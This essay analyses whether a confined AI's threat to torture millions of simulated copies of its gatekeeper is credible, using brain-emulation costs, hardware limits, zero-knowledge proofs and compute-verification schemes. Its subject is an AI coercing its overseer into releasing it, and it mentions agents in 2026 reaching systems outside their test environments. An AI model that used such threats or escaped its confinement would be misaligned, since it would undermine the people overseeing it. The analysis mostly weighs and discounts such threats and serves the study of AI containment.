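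Dave would also notice if he had no heartbeat or couldn't feel his tongue, so the simulation has to include a body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how accurate that body must be. Some researchers think a person's moods and skills depend on their own hormones, muscles and limbs. Others expect a simpler body to be enough, because people lose limbs and have organs replaced without becoming someone else. If the copy only has to sit in a chair for ten minutes, the simulation can omit Dave's tennis serve but must include his sore back.

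Simulating other people could take more computation than any other part of the scene. If Dave asks a colleague for a second opinion, the AI has to simulate the colleague too. A behavioural model might be good enough for someone he barely knows, but if the AI had to emulate a close friend's brain as well as Dave's, the computation would double.

The simulator can also recover from mistakes. Bostrom suggests that if someone noticed a flaw, the simulator could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Repeating ten seconds takes only ten more seconds of computing, plus storage for an earlier state of the brain. But Dave might notice a flaw and keep quiet about it, so the simulator would need to read his thoughts from the activity of his simulated neurons.

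### Compressing a copy

A threatener might be able to avoid simulating every neuron. AI companies often train a small language model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, and a threatener could similarly train a neural network to imitate an emulation of Dave. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough both for human abilities in general and for imitating a particular person, that network would need about 1/300 as much arithmetic as the event-driven emulation.

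Neuroscientists already use another simplification, the mean-field model, which follows the average activity of large groups of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) discusses these models and explains that simulations of individual spikes take a lot of computation and are hard to fit to a particular person. Mean-field models take much less computation, but two people could have similar averages and completely different memories, so a mean-field copy of Dave might have his brain rhythms without knowing his mother's name.

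Distillation could preserve more, at least for a few seconds at a time. Dave's memories and synapses hardly change in a few seconds, so the network would only have to learn how a nearly fixed brain responds to what it sees and hears, and any errors would have little time to build up. The threatener could run the full emulation through thousands of short scenes and train the network on the results. Recording the activity of the simulated neurons as well would give the network far more to learn from than Dave's words and movements alone.

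Simulating Dave over years is much harder, because what he does next year will depend on what he learns, forgets and comes to regret in the meantime. The network has to learn how he changes as well as how he responds, and short scenes can't show how he changes. The threatener may need examples that last for years, and at $40,000 an hour, one year of the full emulation running at normal speed costs about $350 million. A small error in how the network updates Dave's memories would also affect everything he did afterwards. No brain emulation exists to distil, so these are only reasons to expect the difficulty to grow with the length of the simulation.

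A duplication threat needs an accurate copy for only a few minutes, which favours compression. But in those minutes, the copy can need memories from any part of the person's life. If none of the training scenes happened to remind Dave of his childhood front door, the network might never have learned its colour.

Compression also makes it less certain that the copy feels anything, even if Bostrom is right that a detailed enough emulation would. A distilled network might produce Dave's answers by different steps, which would make it a behavioural model again, though a very good one. The threatener would also still have to build the full emulation first, because the network has to be trained on a working one.

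## How many copies could a confined AI run on known hardware?

Dave may not know how the AI would copy him, but he can find out how many chips are in the box. Their speed and memory limit the number of copies, however clever the AI is. The calculations below use published hardware figures, but the calculations themselves don't come from a published source.

### The limit

Every copy needs a certain number of operations per second and a certain amount of memory, and the AI can run out of either. The number of copies it can run at one time is therefore at most

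the smaller of (total FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per copy) and (total memory ÷ memory per copy).

The copies don't all have to run at once, because Elga's rule covers different times as well as different people. Over a longer period, what limits the AI is the supply of copy-seconds, where a copy-second is one second of one copy's life. If the copies run at normal speed, the number over a period is at most

copies at one time × length of the period ÷ time each copy runs.

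Speeding the copies up helps when memory is the scarce resource, because the chips then have arithmetic to spare. A full emulation on 20,000 H100s, for instance, could run at about five times normal speed. It doesn't help when arithmetic is scarce, because a copy running twice as fast needs twice as many operations per second.

### What an outsider can find out

The people who built the box can count its chips, and someone without access can still make a fair estimate. The research institute Epoch AI, for example, often works out a large data centre's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

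An electricity meter would also be enough to estimate the maximum number of chips the AI could run at full load. A typical AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If the AI's building never draws more than 2 megawatts, it can run only about 1,000 such chips at full load.

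A chip's speed depends on the kind of arithmetic it does. An H100's speed rises from 67 trillion operations a second to about 1,000 trillion when it multiplies large grids of 16-bit numbers, and to 1,979 trillion when the numbers have only 8 bits. Real programs often run far below these speeds, as the largest brain simulation did, so the AI would probably run fewer copies than these speeds would allow.

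Total memory is 80 gigabytes per H100. Disks in the box could store paused copies but are too slow to run them at normal speed. The AI can run copies from when it first knows enough about Dave to copy him until somebody switches it off. Any computing it uses for its own thinking leaves less for the copies.

The computing power that one copy needs is much less certain than the capacity of the hardware. Estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s to 10^25 FLOP/s and above, so an outsider could know the hardware's capacity to within a factor of two and still be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of many thousands.

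Dave can't trust a hardware check he makes after hearing the threat, because if he is a copy, the electricity meter will show whatever number the AI chose. He should rely instead on what he learned before the copies' simulated experience begins, which in Armstrong's story is five minutes before the threat. A copy would remember those facts as accurately as the original does if the AI can copy memories but can't invent them. Elga made the same assumption about Dr. Evil.

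### Armstrong's threat on 100,000 H100s

Armstrong's AI promises several million copies. Suppose that means three million, and that the box contains 100,000 H100s, which can perform 10^20 operations a second at their 16-bit speed. If a copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's abilities, each copy takes up one chip and 100,000 can run at once. The AI can get through three million in 30 batches:

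30 batches × 5 minutes = 2.5 hours

30 batches × 1,000 years = 30,000 years.

The AI could put every copy through the last five minutes the same day, but it would need 30,000 years to torture them all as threatened. Even this estimate is generous to the AI. At the chips' ordinary speed, it could run only 6,700 copies at once, and giving each copy five minutes would take about 37 hours.

If each copy is a full emulation occupying 20,000 chips, only five can run at once, so three million copies would take 600,000 batches. Simulating five minutes for every copy would take three million minutes, or 5.7 years, and the torture would take 600 million years. Running the emulations at five times normal speed would reduce these times to about 14 months and 120 million years.

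### The cost of doubt and the cost of punishment

Simulating a thousand years of punishment takes about 105 million times as much computing as simulating the five minutes that create the doubt, whatever the hardware and however much computation a copy needs. If each copy runs on one chip at $2 an hour, running three million copies for five minutes each would cost $500,000. Running them for a thousand years each would cost about $53 trillion, nearly half of the world's annual economic output.

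A single matching copy should reduce Dave's credence in being the original to one half, and five should reduce it to one sixth, so the AI doesn't need millions of copies to make him doubt who he is. If it ran five full emulations at a time for five minutes each, it could complete 1,440 in a day.

Dave should therefore judge separately whether the AI could have run copies of him and whether it could punish them as it says. Judging by the hardware alone, he might find the first claim quite plausible and still dismiss the second.

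The AI only has to punish the copies who refuse. If 999 in every 1,000 give in, it still has 3,000 copies to torture for a thousand years each. Even if it could use all 100,000 chips to run them 33 times faster than real time, this would take 30 years.

The AI could make a smaller threat that it has the hardware to carry out. Suppose it expects to keep its hardware for 30 days after Dave refuses, and that torture is bad in proportion to how long it lasts. Running five emulations at a time at normal speed, it could torture five copies for 30 days each or 150 copies for one day each. These threats are equally strong to a target who cares only about himself, because N × h, the number of copies times the harm to each, is the same. A conscientious gatekeeper considers h × N/(N + 1) instead, so the first threat amounts to 25 days of torture for him and the second to just under one day. An AI with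 limited hardware would do better to threaten him with a long punishment for a few copies than a short one for millions.

Thirty days may be far too long if Dave is standing next to the switch. If he can reach it in a minute, the AI has only that long to run its copies. However, the AI writes the words on the screen, so it could have run and punished the copies before showing the real Dave its message. The limit would then depend on how long it had already had the hardware and the information needed to copy him.

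### Larger machines

One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and the largest AI data centre by this measure is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives its capacity in August 2026 as about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to run 55 full emulations at once.

*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, puts worldwide sales at 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is enough for about 1,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else. An informal estimate for the end of 2026 is about 2,000 emulations, based on a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents. It draws on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects 100 million by the end of 2027. The true number for 2026 may be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total at the end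 of 2026 would be about 53 million, enough for about 2,600 emulations.

The table shows how long each machine would take to run three million copies at normal speed.

| Hardware | Kind of copy | Copies at once | Five minutes each | A thousand years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | One chip | 100,000 | 2.5 hours | 30,000 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 20,000 chips | 5 | 5.7 years | 600 million years |
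| Colossus 2 | One chip | 1.1 million | 15 minutes | 3,000 years |
| Colossus 2 | 20,000 chips | 55 | 6 months | 55 million years |
| World, 40 million H100-equivalents | One chip | All 3 million | 5 minutes | 1,000 years |
| World, 40 million H100-equivalents | 20,000 chips | 2,000 | 5 days | 1.5 million years |

The emulation figures are rough, partly because Epoch converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas an emulation is limited mainly by memory.

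Running all three million emulations at once would take 60 billion H100s, about 3,000 times the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, one site would match 60 billion H100s in about nine years. But if that site used as much electricity per unit of computing as Colossus 2, it would need about fifteen times as much as the world now produces.

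### Ways around the limit

The AI might find a way to simulate a person with much less computation, because nobody has proved a minimum. To run three million copies at once on 100,000 H100s, it would have to fit each one into 33 trillion FLOP/s, a thirtieth of Carlsmith's figure, and 2.7 gigabytes of memory. That is hard to rule out, since 2.7 gigabytes is about twenty times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. Completing the torture within a year would be much harder. Each copy would have to live a thousand times faster than Dave on the same hardware, which leaves 33 billion operations for each second of its experience, a small fraction of what a phone can do in a second.

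The copies could also share memory. For the first few minutes their synapses are nearly the same, so the AI could store Dave's wiring once and keep only the differences for each copy. Companies do something similar with chatbots, where many conversations share one stored model. The AI would have to recalculate each synapse's temporary state from recent spikes instead of storing it, which takes extra arithmetic. Arithmetic would then become the limit. Each copy would need at least 4,800 H100s, so the 100,000 chips could run at most about 20 emulations instead of five. Over a thousand years, the copies' synapses would diverge, leaving less and less to share.

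If the copies were deterministic and received identical inputs, the AI might compute one run and count it as a million. But that run would produce only one experience, whether or not a million identical runs would count as separate experiences.

A better trick would be to compute the shared beginning only once. The AI could run one copy through the first four minutes and 55 seconds, save its state, and start three million copies from there, each with different random noise. Every copy would remember the full five minutes but would have existed separately for only the last five seconds, when it makes its decision. Running five emulations at a time, the AI could finish in about 35 days instead of almost six years. The trick would save almost no computing time on the punishment, because that comes after the copies have separated.

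The AI might also get hold of hardware that nobody assigned to it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their test environments. If an AI did this unnoticed, Dave's count of the chips in the box would no longer show how much hardware it could use. It might have far more if it could use everything its developer used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, enough for 87 emulations. If the AI reached hardware beyond its developer's, outsiders would struggle to know where to look, because the data centres that Epoch had identified by March 2026 accounted for only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity.

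Stolen chips would be awkward to use for this, however. Light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in one 100-microsecond step of the simulation, so an emulation running at normal speed needs most of its chips close together. Moving one copy's 2.7 petabytes of synapse data to another site would take about 250 days at a gigabit per second. An AI that can take over a large data centre has also already escaped from its box, so it needs Dave less.

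### Threats to simulate later

The AI might admit that its present hardware is too small and promise to run the copies once it has more. If it is prepared to wait for decades, its current hardware doesn't limit how many it could run. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

Under Elga's rule, copies that don't exist yet can still give Dave reason to doubt who he is now. Suppose he were certain that an AI would run a million matching copies of him in 2060, each reliving this afternoon. He should then be almost certain that the year is 2060, even though his calendar shows 2026, because the copies would see the same date on theirs.

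He can't be certain that the AI will ever run the N copies. If his credence that it will is p, his credence in being one of them is p × N/(N + 1), because p affects the calculation in the same way as his credence that copies would be conscious. The result can't exceed p, however much hardware becomes available, unless he gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in his position.

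The AI can keep its promise only if it survives or finds a successor, its record of Dave survives, it obtains the hardware, and it still wants to use that hardware on him. If Dave thinks each of these has an even chance given the ones before it, p is about 6%. He can also lower p by switching the AI off and erasing its disks. He has no such advantage against a threat based on copies that have already run, because he can't change how many there were.

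The promise becomes weaker still if the AI will make copies only if the original refuses. Any copy then lives in a world where the original refused. Suppose Dave reasons, like the conscientious gatekeeper, that the original decides as he does. If he opens the box, the original opened it, so the AI had no reason to make any copies. Dave was therefore the original, and he released the AI because he feared copies that didn't exist. If he refuses, the chance that he is a copy who will be tortured is at most p. He should give in only if p × h × N/(N + 1) is greater than c, the harm of releasing the AI. With p at 6%, the torture would have to be at least 16 times as bad as the release.

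The AI could instead promise to run the copies whatever the original does, and to spare the copies who open the box. But then an original who opened the box would be helping the AI get the hardware it needs to run them.

Dave's employers could also promise to run two million simulations of this afternoon for every million the AI runs, and to reward the copies of Dave who refuse. This is Elga's brain race, except that neither side has built its brains yet, so Dave would have to guess which side will end up with more computers.

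## Could a threatener prove that it ran a given computation?

Dave can count the chips in the box to work out how many copies the AI could have run, but not whether it ran any. He might reasonably ask for proof. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been developing ways for one computer to prove to another that it has done a given computation.

### Fixing the claim

The AI would have to prove that program P, started from state S, ran for T steps and gave output O. For a copy of Dave, P is the brain simulator and S is the state of his brain and surroundings five minutes before the threat. T is three million, with each step simulating a tenth of a millisecond, and O is whatever the copy typed. If the simulation needs random noise, P can generate it from a number stored in S, so the same S always leads to the same O. The proof would not show whether P simulates Dave faithfully.

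The AI must first fix P and S, or it could choose them afterwards to fit the output it wanted. It may not want to reveal them, and it couldn't send 2.7 petabytes of synapse data through a text channel anyway. It can send a hash instead, which is a string of typically 32 bytes calculated from the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same one. The hash therefore commits the AI to one P and one S without revealing either. (The AI should mix in a secret random number before hashing, so that nobody can test guesses about the data.)

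The AI can also make the commitment with a Merkle tree, which lets it reveal a small part of the data later. It hashes each piece of data separately, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. To show Dave the strength of one synapse out of 170 trillion, it sends that value and 48 hashes, about 1.5 kilobytes in all. Dave can then check that they produce the root he already has.

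### A small proof, step by step

Dave could check the claim by running P himself, but he would need about as much computing as the AI used. In 2008 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that a weak computer can check a powerful one's work by asking it a series of random questions that would almost certainly expose a false result. Their method suits work that many processors can do in parallel, because the number of questions grows with the number of steps that must happen in order.

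A succinct proof replaces this exchange with one short message that is quick to check. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces someone a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A proof can be succinct, zero-knowledge, or both.

Here is a simplified version of one common method. Suppose P is the rule "double the number and add one", S is 3, T is 4, and the AI claims that O is 63. It runs the program and records every state:

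3, 7, 15, 31, 63.

Dave could check every step of this computation, but not of one with a billion steps. So the AI finds the simplest polynomial f(x) that passes through these numbers, with f(0) = 3, f(1) = 7 and so on up to f(4) = 63. It commits to f by hashing a long list of f's values before it knows which ones Dave will ask for.

If every step followed the rule, then f(x + 1) − 2f(x) − 1 is zero when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3. It must therefore be a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). In this case,

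f(x + 1) − 2f(x) − 1 = −1/6 × x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The AI also commits to the multiplier, −1/6. Dave then picks a value of x at random, say 10. The AI replies that f(10) = 1,543 and f(11) = 2,247, and sends the hashes to show that both were on its list. Dave calculates that the left side, 2,247 − 3,086 − 1, and the right side, −1/6 × 10 × 9 × 8 × 7, both equal −840.

If the AI had claimed 64 instead of 63, the two sides of the equation could be equal for at most four values of x, whatever multiplier it chose. If Dave picks x at random from two billion values, the AI has at most a one in 500 million chance of passing the check. A longer program needs a more complicated polynomial, but Dave still checks only a few points.

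Real systems replace fractions with remainders after division by a large prime, and they test that the committed values lie on a simple enough polynomial. The AI can hide the states by adding random terms that change f everywhere except at the recorded steps. It can also derive the "random" questions from its own commitments, so Dave doesn't have to be there to ask them.

### What proving costs

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, does this for ordinary software. It runs the program one instruction at a time and records the contents of the processor's registers and memory in a table. It then turns the rules of the processor into equations that the rows must satisfy. For an "add" instruction, as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains, the number in the destination register must equal the sum of the two source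 registers, ignoring any overflow beyond 32 bits. (Despite the name, some zkVMs produce proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge.)

Proving a computation is far slower than running it, though the gap is closing. a16z crypto's *Building Jolt* reports that zkVMs historically needed about 100 million times as much computation as running a program directly. Much of the recent progress comes from Ethereum, a blockchain whose developers want to prove each new block of transactions. Ethproofs (2025), which tracks these proofs, reports that between January and December 2025 the average time per block fell from almost 17 minutes to 15.9 seconds, and the average cost from $1.69 to under 4 cents. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) gives the developer's own figures for a preview version of the OpenVM zkVM, which averaged 5.0 seconds per block on four graphics chips in July 2026.

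A block takes hundreds of millions of instructions, according to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*. If a typical block takes 300 million, each of OpenVM's four chips proves about 15 million instructions a second. One core of an ordinary processor runs about 3 billion a second, only 50 times what the four chips together can prove. But an H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second, 4.5 million times what one chip can prove. *ZK-Tracer* (2026) cites a similar slowdown, of hundreds of thousands to millions of times.

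Brain simulations are harder to prove because they normally use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. zkVMs don't support these directly, so they imitate each operation with many simpler instructions. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) calls this "extremely costly". For an investment problem in *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), the part of the program that relied on floating-point arithmetic took 17% of the time in a normal run but accounted for 74% of the instructions to prove.

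Proofs designed for language models are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving time per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). The earlier zkLLM system takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75, partly because it runs on a faster chip and doesn't hide the model. FlashProve does hide the model and takes 0.56 picoseconds on an H100 chip. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, which an H100 at its 16-bit speed completes in 0.002 picoseconds. By this rough comparison, proving with FlashProve takes about 280 times as long as running the model at full speed.

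Some published speeds are only projections. *NanoZK* (2026) projects that proving a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would take about two minutes on graphics chips, based on tests of smaller models on ordinary processors.

### Five minutes of Dave

The table applies these rates to five minutes of one copy, at the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour. The calculations don't come from a published source, and they treat OpenVM's chips as equivalent to H100s.

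| Copy and method of proof | Cost to run | Cost to prove | Proving time on the chips that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-chip neural network, at FlashProve's rate | $0.17 | $47 | 23 hours |
| Full emulation, if FlashProve's rate applied | $3,300 | $930,000 | 23 hours |
| Full emulation in a zkVM, one instruction per operation | $3,300 | $3.6 billion | 10 years |
| Full emulation in a zkVM, imitating floating-point arithmetic | $3,300 | $1.8 trillion | 5,000 years |

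A threatener would easily have enough computing power to prove that it ran a one-chip copy, at least if the copy was built like a language model, as the distilled network described earlier might be. The proving would take less than a second if it could be spread perfectly across 100,000 H100s.

The $930,000 figure for a full emulation is probably much too low, because a shortcut for checking language models saves little on an emulation. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers. To check whether A × B = C, Dave can multiply a random list of numbers by B and then by A, and see whether multiplying the same list by C gives the same answer. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. An event-driven emulation already skips most of this multiplication.

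A zkVM could also have built-in support for the arithmetic that neurons need. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes this for AI training, and estimates that multiplying two floating-point numbers and adding the result to a total would take about 90 equations, instead of about 1,000 instructions. The shortcut for grids doesn't work directly on floating-point numbers, because computers round them after each operation and the two ways of calculating the answer round differently.

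Memory is another obstacle, since an emulation already fills the memory of its chips. *Proving CPU Executions in Small Space* (Nair, Thaler and Zhu, 2025) describes a way to substantially reduce a zkVM's memory use while potentially taking much less than twice as long. Committing to the synapses looks manageable. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to a model's parameters took at least 124 seconds per billion, so 20,000 similar chips could commit to one number per synapse in about 18 minutes.

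A general-purpose zkVM therefore can't feasibly prove five minutes of full emulation, though a specialised system for proving simulated neurons might be able to. Proving the thousand years of punishment would be harder still, by the same factor as running them.

### Once or a million times

The five numbers in the example are correct whether the AI calculated them once or a million times, today or last year, so the proof would look the same in every case. The AI has to work out every state at least once to make the proof, so a valid proof is good evidence that the computation ran once, but not that it ran again. The AI could attach the same proof to a threat against a million copies when there had been only one.

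Dave can find out roughly when a run happened. If he chooses a random number and the AI has to include it in S, the run can't have started before he chose it. If the AI sends him a hash of the output, the run must have finished before he received it. For copies that ran before Dave heard of them, the AI could have replaced his number with a public one that nobody could predict, such as a lottery result.

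To prove that it ran a simulation N times, the AI has to make the runs different. It can give each copy its own noise, commit to N inputs and N outputs, and prove that each input leads to its output. Dave must also be sure that the noise really affects the simulated brain, or the AI could run one copy and attach a million different labels to it. The AI can combine many proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes, but it still has to generate them all. For the three million one-chip copies in Armstrong's threat, generating the proofs would cost $140 million, compared with $500,000 to run the copies.

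Dave can reduce this cost by checking a random sample. The AI commits to all three million inputs and outputs, Dave picks ten, and the AI proves only those, for $470. If half the runs were invented, the chance of all ten being genuine would be less than one in a thousand. Ten checks are enough because Dave's credence in being the original is almost the same with 1.5 million copies as with three million.

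Even a perfect set of proofs shows only a minimum number of copies, because the AI or somebody else could have run more that the AI didn't mention.

A proof of sequential work shows that a minimum amount of time has passed. The AI hashes Dave's random number, then hashes the result, and repeats this for billions of steps. Extra chips don't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. If Dave knows how fast the best hardware can hash, he can work out the minimum time the chain took. But one chip could produce the chain while the others were idle, so the chain alone isn't evidence of copies. The AI would have to tie it to the simulation, for instance by using each hash to generate the noise in the simulation's next moment.

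Dave could also look for evidence of the resources the copies used. In a memory challenge, someone asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of data and times its replies. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast disk takes several microseconds, so a fast enough answer shows that the data was in memory. The AI could use this to show that it was holding many brain states at once. However, if the copies shared one stored set of wiring, the AI could answer questions about a million of them without storing the wiring separately for each one.

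### Evidence from the hardware

Researchers have proposed ways to verify computation without proving every step, so that countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. One way is to rerun random samples of the work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes devices called network taps, which would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would pick some at random, and the chips' owner would have to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre, which would rerun the work and compare the results.

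The inspectors can rerun the computation on a powerful machine they don't trust. A small computer that they do trust can give that machine the inputs and withhold the answer the owner claimed, so the machine can't just repeat it. For the results to match exactly, the owner must also record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how it divided the work, since these affect rounding.

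If 300 random checks find no faults, the inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 checks, the figure is 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips running the old zkLLM system could check a fleet of 200,000 in this way. If no proof failed in a day, the inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the fleet's work broke the rules.

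This approach would make a full emulation much cheaper to check. The AI could hash the emulation's whole state every ten simulated seconds. If 20,000 chips each processed about 100 gigabytes a second, each hash would take 1.35 seconds, and the hashes for the full five minutes would take about 40 seconds in total. Rerunning one ten-second stretch would cost about $110. Checking a sample of stretches might miss a single false step, so the AI could run Dave's copy honestly and then change the copy's answer from "yes" to "no". But it couldn't easily invent most of the run. This estimate also doesn't come from a published source.

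Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer hashes intermediate results during training, and an auditor later picks a training step and some values within it. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and uses a zkVM to prove that the selected values are correct. If 1% of the values in a block are wrong, a check of 4,605 sampled values has a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing every error. The team estimates that proving one full training step of a model with 405 billion parameters would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000. Without sampling, the proof would take over 100,000 times as much work. Nobody has built the system yet. The team considers its riskiest milestone to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward half of a training step, even for a model with a million parameters.

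They also want a network tap as an independent check. Without one, a developer could invent consistent hashes for "phantom computations" that never took place. The tap can also count training steps, because the machines have to exchange data at every step. It could count copies of Dave in a similar way if each ran across 20,000 chips, since the chips would have to send each other spikes throughout the simulation. A copy that fitted on one chip would produce no such traffic.

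Secure hardware offers evidence that is easier to produce. With confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program. The program could count its runs and include the total in the statement. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that Nvidia's recent AI chips support confidential computing and thinks it is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial AI. But he warns against relying on it against a determined effort to break it by a country such as the United States or China. Researchers have already compromised several kinds of secure hardware. A threatener would usually own the chips that produced the evidence, so the target would have to trust that the threatener hadn't tampered with them.

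Harack suggests a safer alternative for the most sensitive secrets, a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and occasional inspections to make sure nobody rewires or bypasses the taps.

### Would a threatener let anyone look?

All these hardware schemes require the owner to let others install taps, keep records and answer challenges. A country might agree to this because it wants the other side to accept the same rules. A threatener's reason to cooperate is that it wants the target to believe it.

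The threatener's task is also easier in one respect, because it only has to show that it ran something. A country that has promised not to build a dangerous AI has to show that it isn't building one in secret, which is why Cankaya also worries about hidden radio signals and unused memory.

But anyone who can inspect a threatener's machines may also be able to switch them off. Suppose a criminal with a data centre claims to be running copies of Dr. Evil. If he lets inspectors in, they will learn where the copies are, and the police may rescue them. He would do better to prove his claim remotely. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the program and the brain data as well as his location. If each copy runs on one chip, he could prove a random sample of them with little computation. If the copies are full emulations, he could offer signed statements from secure hardware, but Dr. Evil would have to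 trust chips in the criminal's possession.

A confined AI is in the opposite position, because its operators already control the building. They can read the electricity meter, install taps, copy the disks and rerun any period they have recorded. If Armstrong's AI says it ran copies between 2:00 and 2:05, they can pause it and check, and it can't punish anyone while it is paused. They should rely on records the AI couldn't have altered, which is one reason to use taps that only hash and can't be reprogrammed.

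The operators can't inspect hardware they don't control. If the AI claims to have run the copies on stolen chips elsewhere, it needs a proof that can be checked remotely, just as the criminal does. OpenVM's proofs are just under 300 kilobytes each. A proof converted into ordinary characters for a text channel would be about as long as a short novel, and Dave would need a computer to check it.

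## What would a valid proof still leave unproved?

Suppose the AI sends Dave a proof and his computer accepts it. He can be confident that the program P ran from the state S and gave the output O, but he still doesn't know whether P simulates a person. It might be a weather model, or a brain simulator running a brain that the AI made up. If P does simulate a person, that person might not be Dave, or might be sitting in a different room. The simulation might feel nothing, and the AI might not punish anyone.

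### Surroundings, feelings and punishment

The AI could support its claim about the copy's surroundings by revealing part of S. If it committed to S with a Merkle tree, it could open the branches that hold the text on the copy's screen and a picture of the simulated room, and Dave could compare them with what he sees. But the AI can only prove steps that have already run, so the proof can't show that a copy is still running when Dave reads it. If the AI shut down every copy as soon as the proof was ready, none of them reached the decision Dave now faces.

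A proof about a program can't settle whether the program feels anything, because a functionalist and a supporter of integrated information theory would draw different conclusions from the same proof. *Replication Ethics* (2017) adds that even a conscious emulation isn't necessarily the person it was made from. Dave can ignore this doubt about identity because he is afraid that he is the one inside the computer. If he is, the torture will hurt whether or not he counts as the original Dave.

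The punishment is harder to prove because it hasn't happened yet. The AI could prove that it tortured earlier copies who refused, if it had the resources, but that would only show what it did then. An inspector might find an instruction in its code to torture anyone who refuses, but the AI could delete the instruction after the inspection.

### Testing an emulation against its original

To show that P simulates Dave, the AI would need a test of whether an emulation is faithful. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lists several levels of success. A "functional brain emulation" only has to produce activity typical of brains in general, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. An "individual brain emulation" has to resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of its memories and skills. The top three criteria are passing a "personalized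 Turing test", in which people who know the original can't tell the two apart, having the same kind of experiences, and being the same person. The roadmap leaves these three aside as poorly understood and hard to measure, but a duplication threat depends on the second, having the same kind of experiences.

Even a perfect emulation won't do exactly what the original did, because of noise. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal to tolerate any error smaller than the variation between repeated trials of the same brain. Measuring that variation requires recording the original brain several times. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish and has to predict the next 30. The score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. Nobody can make a recording like that of Dave's brain. An "embodied Turing test" would compare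 behaviour instead of neural activity, for instance by checking whether an artificial beaver builds dams as a real one does. A program could pass by behaving like beavers in general, even if it didn't copy any particular beaver.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose tests ranging from the timing of neurons' spikes to mazes, memory tasks, typing and the recall of personal memories. The emulation should match the original's scores, even where those are low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They note that there is no agreed standard set of tests, and consider even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient".

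All these tests of a particular person need data from that person. If Dave has never taken them, the AI has no scores to compare with its copy's. He could take them now, but that would give the AI more of the information it needs to copy him.

The position would be different for someone who had already paid for an emulation of himself and tested it thoroughly, though no such emulation exists yet. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. If the emulation's makers had published a hash of its brain data, a thief could prove that S contained the same data, and the owner's test results would be evidence that the copy was good.

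### Sealed predictions

The AI could try to impress Dave without any of his test scores. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson points out that if you tell someone what you predict he will do, he may do something else to spite you. But you can seal the prediction in an envelope for him to open afterwards, or send him a cryptographic commitment and reveal the key later. The AI could send Dave a hash of the reply it expects from him, wait for him to type his reply, and then show him the prediction.

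Suppose it correctly predicts a ten-word reply. The calculation below doesn't come from a published source, and the chances per word are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for a conversation like this one. Each is the chance of getting the next word right if all the previous ones were right.

| Who makes the prediction | Chance per word | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows English but not Dave | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
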